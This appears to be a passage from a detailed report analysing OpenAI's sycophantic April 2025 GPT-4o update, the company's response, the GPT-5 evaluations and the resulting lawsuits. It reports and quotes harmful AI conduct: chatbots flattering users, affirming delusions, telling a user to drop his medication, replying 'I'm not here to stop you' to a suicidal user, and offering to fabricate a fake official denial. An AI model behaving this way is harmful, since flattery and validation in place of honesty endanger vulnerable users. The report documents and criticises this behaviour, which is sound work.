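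Fear of lawsuits is an even weaker reason for not warning users. The rules of evidence on later repairs would generally prevent plaintiffs from using such a warning to prove negligence, and OpenAI had already published far more damaging admissions.

OpenAI's clearest fault after the rollback was failing to notify users. It is less certain that this breached a legal duty, because a court would consider whether the danger from a finished conversation was substantial enough. The failure was most serious for users who had acted on the model's responses or were about to, because a notice in early May might still have helped them.

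### The search for harm

When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it could not see how often disturbing conversations occurred. In June, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees then offered him help, and that some described relatives' or friends' difficult experiences.

After GPT-5's release in August, Heidecke's team estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that were bound to make headlines. Some mental health professionals told the newspaper that the company might still be understating the risk, because studies have suggested that 5% to 15% of the population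 may be prone to delusional thinking.

Estimates from after August are of little use for judging the April update. To learn what the update had done, OpenAI would have had to compare conversations from 24 to 29 April with those from the week before, using the same classifiers on both. This would have shown whether the model endorsed delusions more often and whether vulnerable users stayed in conversation longer, though not what happened to people after they closed the app. OpenAI had used similar classifiers in its study with MIT, so it could probably have done this within weeks. It has never published such a comparison.

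OpenAI did act in other ways on what it learned. By November 2025 ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during long sessions, an idea the company had set aside after the MIT study. OpenAI had also begun searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and could alert parents whose children appeared to be planning to hurt themselves. These measures were probably more useful than a study of one week in April, but they did little for the people who had been hurt that week.

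### GPT-5 and the repair of the cause

OpenAI made its most important repair in GPT-5. In its safety report on the model, it said that it had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI had lacked this kind of safeguard when it trained the April update. In OpenAI's own test, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In an early trial with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. By publishing the scores, OpenAI also moved closer to keeping its promise to make sycophancy tests part of the release process.

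A company's own test can overrate a model trained on a similar score, so independent results matter more. The most careful independent study is by Kirgis and colleagues, who in October 2025 tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in the ChatGPT app and through the API. A third model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, each opening with one of 14 prompts about conspiracies, delusions or dubious science. Two research assistants graded every reply for four kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four kinds of good behaviour, such as disagreeing and suggesting outside help. They also rated how strong each instance was.

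In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. It was also worse at judging when to suggest help. It did so most often at the fourth turn and less often after that, whereas GPT-5 suggested help more often as the conversation went on, when a troubled user would be more likely to need it. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o helped write a fictional whistleblower's memo, said it looked like a genuine leak, and offered to write a fake official denial.

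The true difference may have been larger. In September, OpenAI had begun switching some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Some of the app replies that Kirgis and colleagues attributed to GPT-4o may therefore have come from a more cautious model.

GPT-5 was still sycophantic. It averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter the simulated user than to disagree with them. In one conversation the user claimed to be riding in an ambulance and then to have reached the hospital, all while typing, and GPT-5 played along. The exact figures are uncertain because each model had only 14 conversations in the app. The conversations were also designed to be difficult, with a simulated user who was losing touch with reality, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-5 flattered ordinary users.

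Others reached similar conclusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better, though it still struggled with users who felt addicted to chatbots.

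These results may not hold for long. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in a mid-August test, and the reverse in their later API tests. OpenAI's October update on users in distress may explain the improvement, in which case the company did announce it. But a model that can improve so much in two months under the same name can also get worse. Later OpenAI models need their own tests. Jain and colleagues found that a profile of the user, which made several other models more sycophantic, had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. That is encouraging, but it covers only one source of sycophancy in one later version, and OpenAI has replaced its main models more than once since then.

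### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. During the launch demonstration it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Many users were distressed or angry, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. One person who ran a creative business called the model's removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to having no choice, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

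Wu followed the same movement until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Neither collection can show what most users wanted, since people content with GPT-5 had no reason to join a campaign to save GPT-4o.

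These users had a serious complaint. Some had spent months learning how to work with GPT-4o, and suddenly withdrawing a chatbot can itself hurt a person who relies on it for comfort. The duty to remove a danger includes doing it carefully, and OpenAI gave no proper notice in August. It could have announced the date several weeks ahead, helped people move their work to GPT-5, and explained why it thought the change was necessary.

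But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that users' affection for GPT-4o is poor evidence that the model was good for them. Some of what users called warmth was probably the sycophancy that OpenAI was trying to remove, and the two are hard to separate. A person who says that GPT-4o was the only one who listened may be describing a real benefit, a harmful dependence, or both.

OpenAI should have taken more care when it brought back GPT-4o. Its own test had just shown that the model was almost three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. The people who chose to go back to GPT-4o were also more likely than average to be attached to it, so the option put the riskier model in the hands of the users it could harm most. A competent adult is entitled to choose a flattering chatbot, but only if they know what they are choosing. OpenAI could easily have put a plain warning beside the option, with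 the two test scores. Switching sensitive conversations to another model was a sensible compromise, though users complained about this too, and OpenAI would have treated them better by telling them clearly each time it switched.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February, more than nine months after the rollback. This was a better withdrawal than the one in August, though two weeks' notice is short for someone who has built a business around a model. In November 2025, while OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o to customers, a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" had called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. This was one person's opinion, and the post was later deleted.

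The retirement also made the episode harder to investigate. On 17 February OpenAI removed programmers' access to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the latest dated version still available is from November 2024. Outsiders therefore can't test the March version or compare it with its predecessor. OpenAI could address this by keeping copies of the March and April versions and letting independent researchers examine them under supervision.

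### Preventing a repeat

Another sycophantic update would most likely come from the same pressures that produced the April one. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

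The target does not prove that OpenAI had gone back to rewarding flattery. People also return to a product because it works, and a company can rule out some ways of pursuing growth. But daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done well in April. In his message, Turley also treated the new model's lack of appeal as an urgent problem only two months after OpenAI had reduced its sycophancy. A manager under that pressure has a strong incentive to dismiss the next vague complaint from an expert tester.

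In the same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky", and the company planned to allow adults to have erotic conversations. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect users' well-being. Consulting experts is an improvement on April, when OpenAI overrode its own experts, but it would have been more reassuring to consult them before announcing the decision.

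Outsiders most need to know whether OpenAI kept its promise to block a launch over behavioural faults even when users like the model. In July 2025 Georgetown Law observed that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. The scores for GPT-5 have since added some detail. OpenAI still has not published its rules for blocking a launch, the testers' objections to later models, or an example of a launch it delayed because a model was too agreeable. It may well have delayed some, since outsiders usually can't see such decisions. If so, publishing an example would be an easy way to earn trust.

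### Whether the delay was reasonable

OpenAI took about three months to replace the March version as the default and more than nine months to retire GPT-4o. The best defence of the three-month delay is that training takes time, and the company had just learned that a hurried update could make a model worse. Another rushed update might have removed the obvious flattery but left a subtler kind, or produced a model that contradicted everyone, as Adler's tests suggested. Few engineers would criticise a company for taking three months to build and test a better model.

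That defence explains why a replacement took until August, but not why OpenAI did so little to protect users in the meantime. It could have told them that the March version was also too agreeable, tested that version and published the score, and shown a notice to people who had used the April update. It could also have sent conversations about delusions or medication to a more cautious model, as it did in September. Building that system would have taken some weeks, but OpenAI already had other models it could use. It could have taken all these steps without developing a new model or taking GPT-4o away from anyone.

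The delay also became harder to excuse as OpenAI learned more. In early May it had good reason to think the worst was over. In June, according to Georgetown Law, the *New York Times* reported that ChatGPT had told one man to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine, and that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. OpenAI responded that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour. From then on it knew of specific, potentially fatal cases involving a product it was still offering.

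Spending three months on GPT-5 was therefore a reasonable way to repair the problem, but OpenAI was separately at fault for not protecting users in the meantime, and that fault was fairly serious from mid-June. Its decision to keep offering GPT-4o after August is easier to defend, because by then the model was no longer the default and many people had asked for it. The missing warning also weakens that defence, since at every stage OpenAI changed the model rather than telling individual users what had been wrong with the old one.

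## How courts and state governments have treated the episode

By early December 2026, nine American states, the Canadian province of British Columbia and dozens of private plaintiffs had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. No widely reported ruling had decided whether the company was negligent or whether sycophancy had injured anyone, and no trial date had been widely reported. Most of what the plaintiffs say about the April update is therefore still allegation.

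| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue in San Francisco |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs sue in San Francisco and Los Angeles |
| 29 December 2025 | Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate sues in federal court |
| 3 February 2026 | A California judge approves the coordination of twelve cases |
| 13 April 2026 | A federal judge refuses to halt the Soelberg case |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues |
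| 12 June 2026 | New York's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI for 42 states |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue |

### The two rulings

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The seven suits of November 2025 came from the families of four other people who had killed themselves and from three people who said that ChatGPT had made them delusional. A week later, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to manage all eight cases. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed in *Order Re* (2026) and included four newer cases. The group is called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431.

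OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because theirs was the oldest case and delay would hurt it most. Murphy paused all twelve cases until the coordinated cases had their own judge, which also stopped OpenAI from challenging the complaints during the pause. He found the cases complex and suited to joint handling, but did not decide whether the plaintiffs were right.

The federal ruling was also procedural. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025. According to the complaints, he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which encouraged his belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. His estate sued in federal court over his own death, and a case in the California group concerns his mother's death. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state case.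 Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because he doubted the state case would settle everything.

Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between harm to others and self-harm. This distinction could matter later. OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 is good evidence that the company knew of a danger to users' own mental health. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI knew a user might kill someone else, although the post did mention anger and impulsive actions.

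### How plaintiffs use the April update

A plaintiff could use the episode to show that OpenAI had notice of the danger, that a safer design was possible, or that the episode caused an injury. Allan Brooks, the Ontario recruiter whom ChatGPT persuaded that his mathematical formula could break the internet, uses it mainly to show notice. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), he alleges that he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025. He asked it more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and it reassured him each time. At its urging, he contacted the National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

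Brooks notes that OpenAI admitted in April that the model had become more sycophantic, and argues that its "purported rollback" did not protect him. This is his best use of the episode because OpenAI had publicly described the fault, and its possible effect on mental health, shortly before he needed protection from it. He could add that Altman had also criticised the version the company returned to.

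Brooks is less convincing when he uses the episode as proof of intent. He alleges that OpenAI "deliberately adjusted" its reward model to favour user satisfaction, and quotes the company's statement about thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI did add that signal deliberately, but it described the loss of restraint on sycophancy as an unintended effect of several changes. The statement was also about how OpenAI trained the April update, which it had withdrawn before May. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained the March version the same way, so the statement may not apply to the model Brooks was using when his delusions began.

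Brooks argues that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT stop a harmful conversation, since it already refuses requests for the text of copyrighted books. He uses this comparison, rather than the rollback, to show that a safer design was possible. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a request for a named book is much easier to recognise than a delusion that develops over hundreds of messages.

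His better evidence comes from Steven Adler, who ran OpenAI's own classifiers over one long conversation. They flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for over-validation and 91% for affirming that Brooks was unique. This suggests OpenAI had a tool that could have detected the problem. A court would also need to know how often the tool flags harmless conversations to judge how useful it would have been.

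Brooks's lawyers have made some mistakes that OpenAI's lawyers are likely to exploit. They attribute a finding by Cheng and colleagues to "OpenAI's own research". The paragraph alleging that ChatGPT caused Brooks's losses mentions "her job and apartment", a phrase apparently left over from another plaintiff's case.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes sycophancy as a feature, "rolled out in 2025", that OpenAI designed to draw users into deeper conversations. The date is wrong, because Sharma and colleagues had measured sycophancy in OpenAI's models in 2023. The claim about design goes beyond the public evidence on the April update, which suggests that OpenAI carelessly pursued users' approval rather than planned to flatter them. Florida also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but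 that ratio means little unless we know what people had asked.

According to PPC Land, Florida also quotes OpenAI's April statement that GPT-4o had "skewed toward" overly supportive responses. This use is fairer, since Florida's main complaint is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and trustworthy. But OpenAI was describing one update that it was withdrawing, and Florida would have to show that the versions OpenAI kept were also overly supportive.

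### Which version each person was using

The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in their request for coordination that all eight cases involved the same version of ChatGPT and harm "in or after April 2025". They meant GPT-4o, which OpenAI changed several times. Comparing the main injuries with those changes does not support their description.

| Case | Alleged injury | Date | GPT-4o version then in ChatGPT |
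|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Suicide | 11 April 2025 | March version |
| Joshi | Shooting at Florida State University | 17 April 2025 | March version |
| Brooks | Delusions | May 2025 | March version, restored |
| Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Fox | Suicides | Summer 2025 | March version, restored |
| Soelberg | Killing and suicide | 5 August 2025 | March version, restored |

Adam Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began to release the April update, so the update cannot have caused his death. The Florida State shooting happened a week before the release, so the update cannot have contributed to that either. Some of the people who died later may have used the update for a few days. For example, if Soelberg had used ChatGPT evenly from the start of April until his death, about 4% of his use would have fallen in the days when the update was live.

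A newer case suggests that the behaviour began before the April update. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines alleges that GPT-4o confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ. By his account, he wrote on 28 March 2025 that he needed help, and the model answered in the voice of God instead of giving him a crisis line. This was four weeks before the April update and just after the March version was released.

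None of these suits is based on the four days alone. Dozens of private cases are pending, and one of the others might be, but its plaintiff would have to show that a serious injury began and developed in less than a week.

The April episode still matters to people the update did not hurt. OpenAI's admission that it had no sycophancy test before releasing the update implies that it had none for the March version either. The Raines can use that admission even though their son never used the update. For people hurt from May onwards, the most important facts are that OpenAI replaced the update with the March version and did not warn users about that version. The release of the update has received most of the public criticism, but it may be only supporting evidence at trial.

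### Whether ChatGPT is a product

To win a strict liability claim, a plaintiff must first persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

It is reasonable to describe ChatGPT as a service rather than a product. It is not a physical object, and each user gets different replies from a system that OpenAI runs and keeps changing. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a negligent-design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

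The plaintiffs' best precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of another chatbot after her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the mother's claims concerned particular design features. In litigation over social media, another federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and considered each disputed function separately. Under that approach, a court could treat the training that made GPT-4o agreeable as a product design without deciding whether ChatGPT as a whole is a product. That seems sensible because OpenAI, like a manufacturer, chose a single design and supplied it to hundreds of millions of people.

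The dispute matters less to a negligence claim, since service providers must also take reasonable care. OpenAI's argument could hurt its defense against such a claim. If ChatGPT is a service that OpenAI controls from day to day, the company's failure to warn users in May 2025 is harder to excuse.

If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, the plaintiffs must prove a defect. Under California law they can argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. When Brooks was sleepless and his brother feared he was manic, ChatGPT told him he was merely "awake", and most people would expect a chatbot not to do that. The argument about risks and benefits is harder to make, because it usually involves comparing the design with a safer one, and nobody can point to the line of code that made the model flatter users. The *National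 Law Review* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that nobody knows precisely why such a system chooses one word over another.

A plaintiff can avoid this difficulty by comparing whole models. For someone injured by the April update, the March version would be an obvious safer alternative, but most of these plaintiffs were using the March version and need a different comparison. GPT-5 is the best candidate, since it scored about a third as sycophantic as GPT-4o on OpenAI's own test. OpenAI will answer that GPT-5 did not exist when these people were hurt. The plaintiffs would then have to show that the company could have used the same training method earlier, which is plausible because the method mainly required a way to score sycophancy.

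OpenAI may also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies as speech that users have a right to receive. The judge in *Garcia* let the chatbot's maker assert its users' rights but wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Another possible defence is Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from claims over what other people publish on them, but it fits these cases poorly because ChatGPT generated the replies itself.

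### Duties over suicide and psychological harm

OpenAI's best argument on duty is that people are not generally responsible for preventing a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California rejected a claim by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after counselling from pastors, holding that counsellors who were not professional therapists had no legal duty to refer him to one. OpenAI can argue that if a pastor who knows the person has no such duty, neither does a company whose chatbot is used by hundreds of millions of strangers.

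The families can answer that the pastors were accused of doing too little, whereas ChatGPT allegedly made matters worse. Florida quotes ChatGPT as telling Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had said he was preparing for his final moments, "I'm not here to stop you". It also quotes ChatGPT urging Adam Raine to hide something he had hoped his family would notice. If a jury finds that these exchanges occurred as quoted and helped cause the deaths, OpenAI would be more like a counsellor who encouraged a suicide than one who failed to prevent it. That is a good reason to recognise a duty, which would not require the company to watch over everyone who is unhappy.

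Four of the families also allege that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, because breaking a safety law can count as evidence of negligence. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists these as the Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Ceccanti cases. Jennifer Fox brought the Ceccanti case. The requirement that the act be deliberate is a serious obstacle, because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to die, and it is doubtful that a language model can do anything deliberately in the legal sense.

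People who survived without physical injury face a different problem, because California has no general duty to avoid causing emotional distress through carelessness. Brooks claims financial, reputational and emotional losses, and a plaintiff in his position usually needs another basis for suing, such as a special relationship with the defendant. Courts limit these claims because distress is common and hard to measure. However, Brooks alleges weeks of delusion, missed meals and lost sleep, which is much worse than ordinary upset. A court could recognise a duty to avoid causing serious mental illness without allowing claims over annoyance.

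The shooting cases raise the question of negligence toward third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the Florida State shooting. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. This defence is stronger than it would be in a case like Brooks's, where the danger was visible in the conversation for weeks and the person at risk was the user.

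### Proving that sycophancy caused the injury

Under California's "substantial factor" test, sycophancy need not be the only cause of an injury, but a plaintiff normally loses if the same harm would have happened anyway. A court therefore has to consider how a less sycophantic model would have responded and what the user would then have done.

Statistics can answer part of that question. If people using a sycophantic model suffer some injury r times as often as similar people using a candid one, the share of injuries among the first group that would not have happened with the candid model is roughly

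(r − 1) / r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 10,000 vulnerable users have a breakdown with a candid model and 15 do with a sycophantic one. The relative risk (r) is then 1.5, and sycophancy accounts for a third of the 15 breakdowns, so any one of those 15 people would probably have had a breakdown anyway. If the second figure were 25, sycophancy would account for 60% of the breakdowns and would more likely than not be to blame for any one of them. A plaintiff whose only evidence is statistical therefore needs to show that sycophancy at least doubles the risk. Nobody has published such a figure for ChatGPT.

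Brooks has an unusual advantage here because his case included something close to an experiment. He eventually described his theory to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". ChatGPT had given the opposite answer dozens of times. Gemini's answer stunned him, and the delusion began to break. If one candid answer helped him so much in late May, one earlier in the month might have spared him most of the harm.

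The comparison isn't perfect. Gemini had not spent three weeks building the theory with him, and long conversations tend to make a model's safeguards less reliable. He may also have been more willing to doubt the theory because none of the agencies he contacted had replied. But he had been asking for honest criticism from the beginning, so it is hard to argue that he would have ignored it.

Most of the suicide cases will be more difficult because suicide usually has several causes, and a family can't show what the person would have done after a better reply. But the conversation logs can show whether the person was hesitating and what ChatGPT said at that point. According to Florida, Adam Raine had wanted someone to find out and stop him. If so, replies that discouraged him from letting that happen are better evidence of causation than general flattery. They also show that sycophancy may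 not have been the main fault, and some of the worst replies in these cases look more like failures to recognise a crisis.

OpenAI could help settle the question by giving a plaintiff's recorded messages to the November 2024 version, the March version and GPT-5 to see whether they would have answered differently. The test would not show how the person would have reacted, and after the first few replies the recorded messages would no longer fit the new conversation. It would still be better evidence than testimony from either side's experts based on general studies.

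### Misuse and earlier illness

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It said that he had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT.

These are substantial points if the records support them. Repeatedly referring someone to a crisis line shows some regard for their safety, and a jury can reduce damages when the user was partly at fault. But manufacturers are generally expected to guard against foreseeable misuse. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It published that figure after Adam's death, but it had already tested its models on questions about suicide.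 OpenAI could therefore foresee that people in despair would use ChatGPT, whatever the terms of use said.

*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* appears to cover the same case and reports the man's allegation that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it.

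American courts generally hold careless defendants liable for the injuries they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. If a mild push breaks the leg of someone with brittle bones, the person who pushed them pays for the broken leg. The man's illness therefore doesn't defeat his claim, but it makes causation harder to prove, and OpenAI would owe him only for making his condition worse. Brooks, who says he had no history of mental illness, has an easier time proving causation.

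With 500 million weekly users, OpenAI could be certain that some had bipolar disorder or a history of psychosis. It would be odd if these users, the most predictable victims of a flattering chatbot, had the weakest claims against its maker. The better reading is that their vulnerability means OpenAI should have taken more care, but also reduces the share of their suffering it has to pay for.

OpenAI also has a contractual defence. Brooks says its terms require arbitration and cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user has paid. He argues that the terms are unfair and that he never had a real chance to read them, since a new user accepts them by clicking a large "Continue" button beneath a line of pale text. If OpenAI won this point, many surviving users would get no jury trial and very little money, even if the company had been careless.

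### The states' claims

The states avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation by suing under consumer-protection law. Florida alleges that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and reliability, and that ChatGPT does substantial harm that outweighs its benefits and that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Florida must still prove that harm, but it doesn't have to prove that a particular reply caused a particular person's breakdown. It also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

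On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Like Florida, the eight states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them talking. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

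According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states seek changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models. Much of the litigation concerns children's safety and data collection, so a state could win without a court deciding whether the April GPT-4o update was negligent.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It can also point out that in 2025 it published an account of its model's sycophancy and of its own failure to test for it, which weakens any claim that it concealed the April fault. The states can answer that no comparable warning is known to have appeared inside ChatGPT, and on warnings they have the stronger argument.

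### What OpenAI's documents could reveal

*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) calls the investigation behind the June subpoena the broadest that states have begun against an AI company. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by the newsletter writer theinnovationattorney, connects the subpoena's demand for records on sycophancy to the April 2025 update. The private plaintiffs expect to question at least 20 OpenAI staff and to collect terabytes of records.

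The testers' messages would show how clearly they described the flattery and who read them. Other records could matter more to the plaintiffs hurt after April:

- Notes from 27 April 2025, when OpenAI chose the March version, could show whether anyone warned that it was also too agreeable.
- Any test of the March version in May or June would show what the company knew while Brooks and others were using it.
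- Drafts of a notice to users, if there were any, would show whether OpenAI considered a warning and why it sent none.
- Complaints to customer support could show how early users reported delusions. Brooks says an agent told him that his case revealed a "critical failure in the safeguards".

The records could also help OpenAI. If its staff had compared the March version with earlier ones and found it no more sycophantic, restoring it would look like a careful decision. If they had looked for injured users and found very few, the lack of a notice would be easier to defend.

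The public may not see the internal records for years, because judges often let companies keep them confidential before trial. A settlement could leave them sealed permanently. The state attorneys general are better placed than the families to prevent that, because they can insist on publication as a condition of any settlement.
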